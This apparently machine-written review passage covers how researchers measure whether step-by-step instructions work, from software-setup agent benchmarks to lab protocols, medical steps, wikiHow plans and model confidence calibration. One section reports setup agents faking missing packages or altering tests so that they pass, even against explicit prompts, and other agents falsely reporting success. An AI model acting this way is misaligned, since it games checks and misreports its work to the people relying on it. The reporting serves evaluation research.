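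Identifying the type of an error is also easier than locating it. Kuang and colleagues found that models sometimes named the right type without finding the faulty command. The share of correct descriptions, about half, is therefore a better guide than the share of correct types to how well the agents understood the errors.

Much of the remaining drop from correct fixes to working setups is expected when errors compound. The average README had 2.25 errors, and a single unrepaired one can stop the setup. If Repo2Run with Claude fixed each error independently 47.3% of the time, it would fix both errors in a README with two about 22% of the time, close to the 22.9% of its setups that worked. The same calculation gives 8% for Claude on its own, but only 3.1% of its setups worked. Some agents suggested a correct fix and then left it out of the script, and some introduced new faults.

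*EvoConfig* (Guo, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) later added a second agent that diagnoses the result of each command. With DeepSeek-V3, EvoConfig raised the share of correct fixes from Repo2Run's 41.2% to 45.9%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do considerably better.

### How the choice of test changes the verdict

In EnConda-Bench, a setup counts as working if the project's test files run correctly. Other researchers use looser or stricter criteria, so the same setup can pass one and fail another.

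Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues (2025), in *EnvBench*, chose a lightweight test so that they could cover 994 repositories. The setup script has to finish with exit code zero. For Python projects, a program then reads the code without running it and fails the setup if it finds even one reference to a package that isn't installed. Java and Kotlin projects have to compile. Eliseeva and colleagues acknowledge that this test misses problems that appear only when the software runs.

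One of their experiments resembles a model writing a guide. GPT-4o read the project's documentation and wrote the whole script in one go, without running anything. It succeeded for 5.5% of the Python projects and 8.6% of the Java and Kotlin ones. When it could run commands and see the results, the rates were 6.7% and 29.5%. These rates are low partly because Eliseeva and colleagues had removed every project that a simple standard script could set up. Scripts by human experts passed for only 20 of 30 sampled Python projects, and some of the projects may be impossible to set up.

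Guo and colleagues reported a 78.1% success rate on 324 of the same 329 Python projects, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. They counted a setup as successful if the container built and the project's tests could run, whether or not they passed. Their agent was also more elaborate, so the success criterion doesn't explain the whole difference, but it does mean that 6.7% and 78.1% aren't directly comparable.

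Whether the tests pass can be a poor measure of the setup, because a failed test may reveal a bug in the project rather than in the setup instructions. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction in AES-Bench, a set of 112 setup tasks in nine programming languages. The tests have to run to the end and produce a report, so "5 passed, 2 failed" is a success, while a crash caused by a missing package is a failure. A language model judges the output, and it agreed with human experts on 451 of 460 runs. The best agent succeeded 75% of the time. The weakness of this rule is that a test can also fail because the setup installed the wrong version of a package, and that setup would still count as a success.

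*EnvAgent* (Cheng, Low and colleagues, 2026) instead lists what each environment must contain. Its benchmark has 2,108 weighted checks for 54 repositories, such as whether a tool has the right version or a build command succeeds. This benchmark is also called EnvBench, but it is unrelated to the earlier one. The overall score multiplies the share of environments that build and start by the average weighted share of checks that those environments pass.

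OpenAI's coding agent Codex produced 28 environments that started when it used GPT-4.1 mini and 21 when it used the larger GPT-4.1. But the overall scores were 22.3 and 26.2, which implies that the environments that started passed about 43% of the weighted checks with the smaller model and about 67% with the larger one. Ranking the models by how many environments started would therefore put them in the wrong order. The published results need some care, because Gemini 2.5 Pro has an overall score of 66.8 although only 64.8% of its environments started, and the formula doesn't allow the score to exceed that percentage. A weighted score is also not a probability of success, since an environment can pass 95% of its checks and still be useless because it lacks one library.

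#### Setups that pass one test and fail the next

Three studies applied a looser and a stricter test to the same setups. *SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used 100 of the original EnvBench's Python projects and required each project's tests and documented commands to run without any failure caused by the setup. One agent looks for evidence of faults, and another checks each reported fault by running its own commands. *ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 44 machine-learning projects, nearly all of which can run on a graphics processor (GPU). *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used 51 tasks from published research software, and its final test, which the agents never saw, ran a shortened version of an experiment from each paper.

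| Looser test | Passed | Stricter test | Passed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the code reveals no missing packages | 90% | The packages load inside the container | 38% | Zhou and colleagues |
| The software can detect the GPU | 80–93% | The project runs on the GPU | 42–49% | Wang, Zhang and colleagues |
| No crash, missing package or compilation error | 68% | The paper's experiment gives the expected output | 29% | Wang, Qian and colleagues |

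The first row describes one setup tool, the second gives a range over four agents, and the third combines the runs of five models. In the third row, 82 of 255 runs failed the general check and another 99 failed only the task-specific check. The best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed both checks on 51.0% of the tasks, and the weakest, GPT-5.4 Mini, on 7.8%. All 51 tasks were possible, since a reference script passed on every one.

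In a typical case, GPT-5.3-Codex was setting up AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models. It installed the project's own library, tried it on a toy model and reported success. The paper's experiment then failed at once because another package was missing. In the GPU experiments, two agents installed a package that loaded normally but lacked the compiled parts the project needed. A user who followed either setup would see nothing wrong until they tried to use the software for its intended work.

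The stricter verdicts also have weaknesses. In the SetupX experiments, the same model, Qwen3.5-Plus, did the setups and filled both judging roles, so the judges may have missed the same problems it missed during setup. The DeployBench test is more objective, but someone had to write it by hand for each task. The gap between 90% and 38% matters more for confidence in a guide than the choice of model does in most of these studies, so a user told that a guide is "90% likely to work" also needs to know what counts as working.

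### What a successful run leaves open

A successful run shows that a procedure worked on one machine, on one day, for one reader. Each of these can change.

Correct setup instructions can stop working when the software they depend on changes. Of the ten projects from 2011 to 2018 that Wang, Qian and colleagues included, five needed repairs to work with current software, compared with three of the other 41. One of the five was SILT, a 2011 data-storage program that relied on functions since removed from its libraries. GPT-5.3-Codex got it running by writing a 52-line replacement and changing eight other files. Instructions that were correct in 2011 would now fail at the compilation step. AES-Bench fixes the version of each project's code to keep the comparison between agents fair, but a guide can still break if it downloads the latest version of some other package. An estimate of confidence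 in a setup guide should therefore include the date it was made.

The test machine may also already have software that the user's machine lacks. Eliseeva and colleagues preinstalled several versions of Python and the tools for building Android apps in their containers, because every approach they tried had struggled to install the Android tools. A script can pass in these containers even if it omits a step that many users would need. Running it a hundred times in identical containers would not reveal the missing step, because all hundred runs would succeed or fail together. To estimate how often a guide works for its readers, testers have to vary the machines as well.

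#### When the agent repairs the instructions

The third difficulty is that a capable agent may correct errors in the instructions as it follows them. If a README names the wrong package, a strong model may install the right one without mentioning it, so the run succeeds even though the README is still wrong for the next person. This is why Kuang and colleagues tested their planted errors with a weak model. Even a weak model interprets what it reads, though, and a program can't always run a README exactly as written, because most READMEs mix commands with explanations.

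Agents can also hide a fault without repairing it. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student report from Uppsala University, describes a test with four repositories that needed a package the agents had no legitimate way to get. One package was on a private server that required a password. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake package or altered the tests. Using Qwen3.5-Plus, the SetupX agent made the tests pass in all 16 runs where its prompt had no rule against such workarounds, and in 15 of 24 runs where the prompt forbade them. SetupX and Repo2Run counted most of the fabricated setups as successes.

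Matter then built a simpler agent and gave it a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem. The agent fabricated nothing in 16 runs. The samples are small, but they suggest that an agent used for testing instructions should be able to report failure as easily as success.

Testers therefore have to choose between measuring whether the text is right and measuring whether a capable reader can succeed with it. For the weather-station guide, these correspond to 67% for the instructions as written and 92% for a user who catches most of the errors. A strong agent's success rate estimates something like the second figure. It could help estimate the first only if the agent recorded every departure from the text and somebody checked whether each had been necessary.

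### Stated confidence and actual success

No researcher appears to have asked agents how likely a software setup was to work and compared their answers with the results. This is surprising, because the results are easy to collect.

Researchers have done similar work on other tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) covers Python, database and command-line tasks, but its main method estimates success from the model's internal activity rather than its stated probability.

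For setup itself, the nearest evidence comes from DeployBench, which required each agent to write a final report marked SUCCESS, PARTIAL or FAILED. Among the runs that agents ended themselves, 33 had a PARTIAL report, and only one of these passed the hidden test, so agents were nearly always right when they reported an incomplete setup. Their SUCCESS reports were much less reliable. Sixty of these runs failed the test, and at most 73 (55%) passed, since only 74 runs passed in total, including the one marked PARTIAL.

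Wang, Zhang and colleagues also checked agents' claims, such as that a project was ready to run on several GPUs, against hidden tests. Codex made four false claims of this kind, and the other three agents made between 14 and 20 each. Codex's setups worked about as often as the others', but it made fewer false claims because it often left a field blank when it was unsure. A test of stated probabilities would have to count those blanks as well.

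## Finding wrong steps when the procedure cannot be run on demand: laboratory, medical and everyday instructions

A tester can delete a container and repeat a software setup within minutes, but most other procedures are harder to repeat. A laboratory protocol may take weeks and use up irreplaceable samples, and no one is allowed to test faulty resuscitation instructions on a patient. Robots solve only part of the problem. In *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), experts divided 100 laboratory protocols into 643 pieces of work and assigned 267 of them to a person, even though 45 automated devices were available.

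When a procedure cannot be run on demand, researchers look for wrong steps by comparing the text with a trusted reference, planting errors to see who finds them, asking experts to review the text, or giving people the task and counting how many succeed. Only trials with people show whether the instructions work, and they are slow and expensive.

### Comparing the text with a reference

The easiest method is to compare a model's instructions with a version that people already trust. *BioProBench* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) contains about 556,000 test items made from 26,933 biology protocols. In one of its five tasks, a model writes a protocol and a program scores it against the published one.

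The program converts each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares these lists to measure how similar two steps are. Two steps match if their similarity is at least 0.7. Step recall is the share of reference steps that have a match in the model's protocol, and step precision is the share of the model's steps that have a match in the reference. For example, if the reference has ten steps and the model writes eight, seven of which each match a different reference step, recall is 70% and precision is 87.5%.

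These scores detect missing and unnecessary steps, but they can be high for a wrong protocol and low for a correct one. "Incubate at 37 °C" and "incubate at 4 °C" differ by one number, so they would probably count as a match even if the colder temperature ruins the experiment. A protocol that extracts DNA with a different but equally good kit might match few of the reference steps and get a low score. Neither score depends on the order of the steps. BioProBench tests ordering in a separate task, in which the best models of early 2025 recovered the published order about half the time.

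Liu and colleagues also used BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. Every model scored below 15%, so the models' protocols were worded very differently from the published ones, but these scores can't be used to work out how many of the protocols would have failed.

#### References from real laboratory work

A reference can also come from the changes scientists have made to a protocol. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) compared published protocols with versions that scientists had modified on Benchling, a platform for laboratory work. They turned the differences into 149 questions, each with a list of criteria for a good answer. A language model scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion, and the more important criteria carry more weight.

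Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available points, and eight other models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. No human experts took the test, so it is hard to say how good 59.2% is. The questions are also deliberately difficult, and models might do better on routine changes.

A scientist's change depends partly on which reagents and instruments the laboratory has, so a different change might have worked just as well. To reduce this problem, at least two scientists with PhDs reviewed each question, and ambiguous questions were removed. Still, the models did comparatively badly when the answer depended on what an expert would consider the "best" or "most likely" approach. Sivakumar and colleagues attribute this to a lack of tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice. They may be right, but these are also the questions where a good answer is most likely to differ from the reference and be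 marked wrong.

If someone picked the best of ten answers from Claude Opus 5 each time, the score would rise to about 75%. But picking the best answer requires the criteria, which a scientist at the bench doesn't have.

### Planting errors in laboratory protocols

When researchers plant an error, they know which step is wrong and what it should have been. But they can rarely run a laboratory protocol to confirm that the error would ruin the experiment, so an expert usually has to judge whether it would.

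*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) used this approach in ProtocolQA2, a set of 125 questions. Experts took a protocol, introduced an error that would cause an unambiguous failure, and described the failed result. The model has to name the error in its own words. Because models tend to suggest several changes, each question asks for only one. The earlier version, ProtocolQA, was multiple-choice, and OpenAI rewrote 108 of its questions to require open answers.

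TroubleshootingBench, described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), uses 52 protocols that are not available online. Scientists wrote these down from their own experience and made three questions from each. The errors are often in technique, such as a poor way of breaking up a sample.

| Test | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BioProBench, error task | Recognise whether a step contains an error | F1 score of about 65% for the best early-2025 models |
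| ProtocolQA2 | Name the planted error that explains a failed result | Models scored lower than on the original version |
| ProtocolQA, open answers | Say how to fix a published protocol that failed | 43.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find and fix an error in an unpublished protocol that failed | 48.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| LabCompiler's benchmark | Name the type of error and write a corrected protocol | 77.6% of types correct and a repair score of 54.0 out of 100 for LabCompiler |

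OpenAI also gave its two tests to scientists with PhDs and used their 80th-percentile score, which about four in five of them did not exceed, as a threshold. On open-answer ProtocolQA, the threshold from 19 scientists was 54%, and every model OpenAI tested by July 2026 scored below it. On TroubleshootingBench, the threshold from 12 scientists was 36.4%. All models scored below it in August 2025, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored well above it a year later.

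GPT-5.6 Sol passes the experts' threshold on unpublished protocols but not on published ones. Its two scores are fairly close, while the experts' thresholds differ by almost 18 points, so the result depends at least as much on how hard each test was for the experts as on what the model knows.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on TroubleshootingBench than the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI suggests that the test may be saturated, so that differences between models are mostly noise. With 156 questions, chance can move a score of 48% by about eight points either way. If models have stopped improving at about 50%, some of the questions they still get wrong may have more than one good answer, because different errors can cause the same failure.

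#### What these tests leave out

ProtocolQA2 and TroubleshootingBench tell the model that the experiment failed. Someone about to follow a protocol doesn't have that clue, and the protocol may be correct. So these tests can't show how often a model would object to correct steps.

BioProBench's error task includes about as many correct steps as wrong ones. Its F1 score combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the model reports. In an even mix, calling every step wrong would give an F1 score of 67%, slightly above the best models' scores. An F1 score of 65% on its own therefore doesn't show that a model can tell correct steps from wrong ones.

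The share of steps that are wrong also matters when a checker moves from a test to real instructions. Suppose a checker catches 80% of wrong steps and wrongly reports 20% of correct ones. If half the steps are wrong, 80% of its reports are right. In a hundred 20-step guides with 2% of steps wrong, it would catch 32 of the 40 wrong steps but also report 392 correct ones, so only 7.5% of its reports would be right.

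Liu and colleagues also measured confidence directly. On multiple-choice questions about protocols, o3-mini was right 65.7% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.267. The model would have had a better score, 0.225, if it had stated 65.7% confidence in every answer. The questions cover individual details of a protocol, so the result doesn't show how well the model would judge a whole protocol.

#### Four kinds of planted defect

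Li and colleagues asked a model to repair a faulty protocol without changing the correct parts, and gave it no description of a failed experiment. They planted one defect in each of 2,000 protocols, 500 for each of four kinds of defect.

LabCompiler, a program built for this task, is based on the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It proposes a repair, checks it against the original protocol and tries again if the check fails. One version also stores lessons from 400 other planted errors. The table gives the share of defects whose type the system named correctly, followed by the repair score.

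| Planted defect | Example | Claude Opus 5 | LabCompiler with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted step | The step that stops a reaction is missing | 78.4% / 38.9 | 93.8% / 44.4 |
| Ambiguity | "Add 500 µL" becomes "add an appropriate amount" | 47.4% / 25.3 | 64.2% / 35.3 |
| Replaced parameter or reagent | 37 °C becomes 4 °C | 79.4% / 61.2 | 85.6% / 63.9 |
| Inconsistency between steps | The reagents are for a different number of samples | 54.4% / 56.2 | 66.8% / 72.4 |

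Noticing that a step is missing was much easier than restoring it. Repeated checking helped most where the protocol itself contains the evidence. In a comparison on 400 protocols, it raised the repair score by 10.4 points for inconsistencies but by only 1.7 for deleted steps. The rest of the text can show that two steps disagree, but it may not contain the details of a deleted step.

Scores were lowest for ambiguity, perhaps partly because of the reference used for scoring. If a protocol says "an appropriate amount", the best response may be to ask the user what the experiment needs. LabCompiler is meant to leave such questions to a person when the text doesn't answer them. A score that rewards agreement with the original 500 µL could count asking as a failure to repair the step.

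The repair score includes partial credit, so it isn't a success rate either. Two language models give each repair 2 points if it is complete, 1 if it is partly right and 0 if it fails, and the average is converted to a score out of 100. A score of 54 could mean that 54% of the protocols were fully repaired and the rest not at all, or that 8% were fully repaired and 92% partly, and a partly repaired protocol may still fail.

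#### From planted errors to real ones

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones people make. So Li and colleagues also collected 259 errors from protocols written by teams in iGEM, an international competition in which students engineer biological systems. Experts found the errors and wrote the corrections. None of these protocols contributed to LabCompiler's memory.

| System | Type identified, planted | Type identified, real | Repair score, planted | Repair score, real |
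|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | 50.8% | 43.6% | 35.9 | 39.5 |
| LabCompiler without memory | 66.9% | 54.4% | 46.9 | 45.8 |
| LabCompiler with memory | 77.6% | 76.8% | 54.0 | 55.5 |

The three systems ranked in the same order on both sets, and their repair scores differed by less than four points. Without the memory, though, the systems were clearly worse at naming the type of a real error than a planted one. Lessons from planted errors removed almost all of that gap, improving identification by 22 points on the students' errors and 11 on the planted ones.

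This is good evidence that practice on planted errors carries over to real ones, but the real errors were a selected group. The experts kept a protocol only if it had one main defect, the defect was one of the same four types, and they could defend a correction. This excluded protocols with several interacting mistakes or with a flaw that the experts couldn't agree how to fix. The set also can't be used to estimate how often student protocols are wrong, because all 259 protocols in it contain an error.

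### What expert reviewers miss

All these tests need experts to write the errors, check the answers or confirm the scores, and the experts' limited time restricts how much they can check. Li and colleagues paid reviewers $5 for each planted error they checked and had them check only a fifth of the test set. In BioProBench, biologists reviewed a random 10% of the items.

Experts also miss errors. On TroubleshootingBench, a scientist at the 80th percentile correctly answered little more than a third of the questions, even though the questions said that something had gone wrong. The scientists were reading about protocols that other people had used, and they might do better at their own benches. But a protocol that one expert has read and approved could easily still contain an error of this kind.

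To save experts' time, many researchers use a language model to score responses and have experts check a sample. In the LabCompiler study, two experts scored each response in a 30% sample without knowing which system had written it. Their average scores were within two points of the language models' averages. That supports the comparisons between systems, but averages can be close even when the experts' and models' scores differ on many individual protocols. Judging whether a particular repair is right requires agreement on individual cases.

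### Grading medical steps against guidelines

A grader can often check medical instructions against a guideline, item by item. But counting the mismatches isn't enough, as the feeding tube example from the first section shows. Suppose a model's instructions depart from the British acidity test (feed at pH 5.5 or lower, otherwise X-ray) in one of the following ways.

| What the model's instructions do | Kind of departure | Consequence |
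|---|---|---|
| Go from insertion straight to feeding | Omission | Critical, because nobody checks whether the tube is in the lung |
| Allow feeding up to pH 6.5 | Wrong action | Critical, because more misplaced tubes could pass |
| Leave out why stomach fluid is acidic | Omission | Harmless |
| Send every patient for an X-ray without testing the fluid | Valid alternative | Still checks the tube, but takes longer and uses radiation |

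If the guideline has ten items worth one point each, instructions that omit the acidity test would score 90%, the same as instructions that omit the explanation. Giving the test more weight helps, but instructions with a fatal omission can still score high. A clearer method is to decide beforehand which items are critical and report how many texts get any of them wrong. The fourth row would need a separate decision, because a strict grader would mark the missing test as a critical omission even though the X-ray serves the same purpose.

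Omissions and wrong actions also need separate counts because a longer text usually leaves out less but has more room for mistakes. Some indirect evidence comes from HealthBench Professional, which grades models' answers to clinicians' questions against lists of criteria. OpenAI found that longer answers can score higher because they have more chances to meet a criterion, so it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This lowered GPT-5.1's score from 48.0 to 39.6. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote shorter answers, and its score fell only from 64.1 to 60.5.

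A length penalty is a crude correction for instructions, because it treats a useful sentence telling staff to check the tube the same way as a third reminder to wash their hands, which may not be needed. HealthBench Professional also covers clinical questions in general, so a score of 60.5 doesn't show how often a model's first-aid or medication steps contain a critical error.

### Everyday instructions

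Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepBench*, applied the idea of a critical error to 6,885 procedures from wikiHow, a website of how-to articles. A model gets a goal and writes a full plan. A small language model called StepEval then checks the plan for any fault serious enough to prevent success or make the instructions unusable. It uses the wikiHow version as a reference but accepts different wording, harmless additions and changes of order that keep the necessary actions.

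In one example, the task was to make cake flour from ordinary flour. The wikiHow instructions replace two tablespoons of flour with cornstarch, but the model's plan only sifted the flour several times, so StepEval rejected it. In another, the task was to find out how long a Linux computer had been running. The reference used the command "uptime -p" and the model used "uptime", which shows the same information in a different format. StepEval accepted that plan, though a word-by-word comparison would have given it a lower score.

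On 200 plans that three people had also judged, StepEval's verdict matched the majority's 82.5% of the time. It rejected about 15% of the plans that people considered valid. At that rate, a model that wrote only valid plans would score about 85%, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.1%. StepEval's error rate must therefore be different for GPT-5.6 Sol's plans, so the results on those 200 plans can't be used to correct GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

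The references are also imperfect. Specialists had co-written 96.1% of the articles, and a language model then removed unnecessary steps and corrected the order. Three people reviewed a sample of 200 of the resulting procedures, and at least two of the three judged only 81.5% of them correct.

#### Five shorter tests of the same skill

Judging full plans takes a lot of work, so Rahmani and colleagues also made five shorter tasks from the same procedures. They tested 12 models in 14 configurations and checked whether the models that did well on each task also wrote more valid plans. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on the task as on the full plans.

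| Task | Best score | Rank correlation with valid full plans |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the last step from four options | 78.8% | 0.95 |
| Choose a missing step from four options | 78.2% | 0.85 |
| Find a step that came from another procedure | 71.1% | 0.93 |
| Put shuffled steps back in order | 63.0% | 0.96 |
| Write the next step | 79.7% | 0.89 |

These correlations are high, but they are across models rather than procedures. The models range from small ones that run on an ordinary computer to GPT-5.6 Sol, and larger models tend to be better at most things, so almost any sensible test might rank them similarly. Rahmani and colleagues warn that a model's success on a short task doesn't mean it will write a valid plan for the same procedure. The tasks can help someone choose a model, but they don't give the probability that a particular guide will work.

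Even between models, the ability to find a foreign step does not always match the ability to write a valid plan. Two versions of the small model Qwen3 4B each found the foreign step in about 50% of procedures, but one wrote valid plans 11.2% of the time and the other 57.3%.

In the ordering task, comparing answers with a single reference can again mark valid ones wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol restored the exact order of 86.8% of two-step procedures but only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. Some of these failures are real, but many procedures contain steps that can be done in either order. Someone baking a cake, for example, can grease the tin before or after weighing the flour. Longer procedures have more such pairs, so exact agreement probably understates the model's ability most for the longest procedures.

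Rahmani and colleagues repeated the tests on 214 procedures published in 2026, which most of the models couldn't have seen in training. After adjusting for topic and length, they found that scores on the three tasks that involve choosing or finding a step hardly changed, but the share of valid full plans fell by 16.2 points on average. The models' ranking stayed similar. A model's rank therefore seems to carry over to new procedures better than its success rate does, but a stated probability has to be based on the success rate.

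### Trials with people

The most direct test is to give people a task and see how far they get. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this kind, run by the research organisation Active Site. The trial tested whether chatbots help untrained people learn laboratory skills that someone could misuse.

The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. They worked alone on five laboratory tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no protocols, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who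 had used AI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The AI group was ahead at all but one, the final step of the molecular cloning task, which involves assembling pieces of DNA.

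#### Why the two measures differ

Only nine people completed all three central tasks, so the main measure provides very little information. The true success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to 2.6 times the rate without it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The step counts include partial progress, so they can reveal smaller differences.

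AI also seems to have helped more with some parts of the work than with others. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though that difference could be due to chance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, a difference less likely to be due to chance (P = 0.02). In the cloning task, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents. The AI group requested materials sooner but was no more likely to request the right ones, and starting sooner doesn't help someone finish if a later step depends on a wrong choice.

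The step counts can also make a single advantage look like many. Suppose 90 out of 100 people with AI start a task, compared with 80 out of 100 without it, and everyone who starts has a 70% chance of passing each step. After three steps, about 31 people with AI remain, compared with 27 without it. The AI group is ahead at every step even though AI only helped people get started, so the lead at 21 steps is not 21 separate pieces of evidence.

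The hazard of each step would separate these effects, but too few participants reached the later steps to estimate it well. Hong and colleagues instead used a statistical model of how far each person got. Across the four tasks, the estimated probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%.

#### What the trial says about the instructions

The trial measured how well people did with AI, not whether the AI's steps were correct. Someone who failed may have followed a wrong instruction, misunderstood a correct one or handled the equipment badly. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, which suggests that some of the difficulty lay in skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading. To find out how much of the failure came from the models' text, someone would have to label the steps in the conversations, which would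 raise the same problems of reference and judgement as in the written tests.

The trial also shows how hard it is to predict whether a long procedure will succeed. In a related study, subject specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the three central tasks. The actual rate was about half the prediction for the internet group and about a fifth of it for the AI group. Yet far more people succeeded at cell culture than Hong and colleagues had expected, so predictions that were too optimistic for the whole sequence were not too optimistic for every part of it.

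## What models say about their own steps

A model can rate its confidence in every step of a procedure it wrote at almost no cost, while running the procedure, paying experts to review it or trying it out on people is slow or expensive. Most tests of these self-reports use mathematics or question answering, where a program can check the answers, so their results apply to procedures only by analogy.

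### Four ways to get a number

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a percentage | The task, the steps so far and a request for a number | A stated confidence, such as 95% |
| Read token probabilities | The probability the model gave each token (a word or piece of a word) as it wrote | A score computed from them, such as their product |
| Sample and compare | The same request, sent several times | The share of versions that agree |
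| Re-read | The finished text and a request to review it | A verdict or a second percentage |

#### Asking for a percentage

Researchers can ask any model how confident it is, including commercial models whose inner workings are hidden. But in question-answering tests, Müller and colleagues found that models mostly gave the same few high confidence scores. In models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length, these scores had no meaningful relation to whether the answer was right. On hard questions, the scores from OpenAI's gpt-oss reasoning models matched correctness somewhat better.

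For a procedure, nobody can test the model's answer unless the request also specifies whether the percentage refers to a local label, a survival label or the chance that the step is right if all the earlier ones are.

#### Reading token probabilities

Token probabilities reflect the choice of words as well as the content. If a model is equally likely to write "wash the cells" or "rinse the cells", each verb gets about half the probability, although the choice makes no difference. Longer steps also get lower scores, because the token probabilities are multiplied together. At 99% per token, a 30-token step scores 74% and a 60-token step scores 55%, even if the longer step only adds a harmless explanation.

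Müller and colleagues tested claim-conditioned probability, a method meant to ignore differences in wording. It compares each token with likely alternatives and treats an alternative as a sign of doubt only if it contradicts the original meaning. In principle, "rinse" would support "wash", while "50 mg" would count against "5 mg". But the method still multiplies the results for all tokens, so its scores for long answers fell towards zero and had no meaningful relation to correctness.

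Training can also make token probabilities less informative. Müller and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one option, even when that option was wrong. In reasoning models, much of the uncertainty may lie in the long reasoning before the answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities in four such models. Stated confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones in four of seven comparisons.

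#### Sampling several versions

Agreement between samples was the best-calibrated of the four methods Müller and colleagues tested. They generated ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed as the confidence. Agreement is easy to measure when the answer is a number or a letter, but harder with written steps, because a program has to identify which steps mean the same thing.

A program that compares wording could count "Wash the cells twice in buffer" and "Rinse the cells in buffer, then repeat" as disagreement, because these equivalent instructions share few words. It could also count "Take 5 mg twice a day" and "Take 50 mg twice a day" as agreement, because they differ by only one character, even though the second dose is ten times the first. To catch such a difference, the program would have to extract doses, temperatures and times and compare them separately.

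Two good guides may divide the work differently or take different routes, so step 8 of one may have no counterpart in the other. A researcher can avoid this problem by fixing the first seven steps and sampling only the eighth, but then can't use the samples to tell whether the first seven were right. Agreement between samples also can't reveal an error they all share. If the model always writes instructions for an outdated operating system, ten samples may all contain the same broken command.

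#### Re-reading the work

One way to have a model re-read its answer is to ask it whether the answer is true and use the probability it assigns to the word "true" as the confidence. In several of the models Müller and colleagues tested, this probability was nearly always close to 100%, whether or not the answer was right.

A more critical review can improve calibration. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models from early 2025 a question, then passed the reasoning and answer to a new session for review. On three difficult sets of questions, a neutral request for a second confidence estimate made the average ECE slightly worse, while a request to find flaws improved it. The request to find flaws improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

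Kaddour and colleagues found something similar with coding agents. A forecast made before the work started tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterward, even though the reviewer had more information, but not all the differences were statistically significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) applies the same idea within a single answer, using a prompt that tells the model to name its shakiest step before it states a confidence.

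Models can sometimes recognise errors in isolation that they made while writing. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) reports that models often wrote formal proofs with faulty inferences and then rejected the same inferences when they saw them alone. This supports reviewing steps one at a time, but a reviewer who sees only one step will miss some faults. Step 6 of the weather-station guide, which erases the memory card, looks fine until the reviewer reads step 15. And if a model learned the wrong dose in training, re-reading the step won't supply the right one.

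### Confidence at the moment of error

The most detailed test of whether a model's confidence falls when it makes a mistake is in Theron (2026), *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*. Four fairly small models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4) made 15,200 attempts at school and competition mathematics problems. After each step, the model had to write its confidence as a percentage, once for that step alone and once for everything so far, which Theron called "on-track" confidence.

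Theron then kept only the problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so that the errors would be ones it could have avoided. Claude Opus 5.5 read each solution without the percentages, compared it with the correct solution, and located the first wrong step. It located an error in 2,017 attempts. On a separate set that people had labelled, Claude found the exact step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions and correctly passed 97 of 100 sound ones.

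Phi-4's average confidence in its first wrong step was 99.9%, Mistral's was 99.3%, Llama's was 97.6% and Qwen's was 95.3%. The models' average confidence while they were still on track was almost the same, between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors. Even for Llama, a drop that large was weak evidence of an error, because it also occurred at 4.1% of comparable correct steps.

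Theron measured how well on-track confidence separated sound steps from unsound ones, counting every step from the first error onwards as off track. Later steps are therefore off track more often, so a rule that uses only the step number gets an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74. When steps were compared only with others at the same position, to remove this advantage, on-track confidence had an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.561, close to chance.

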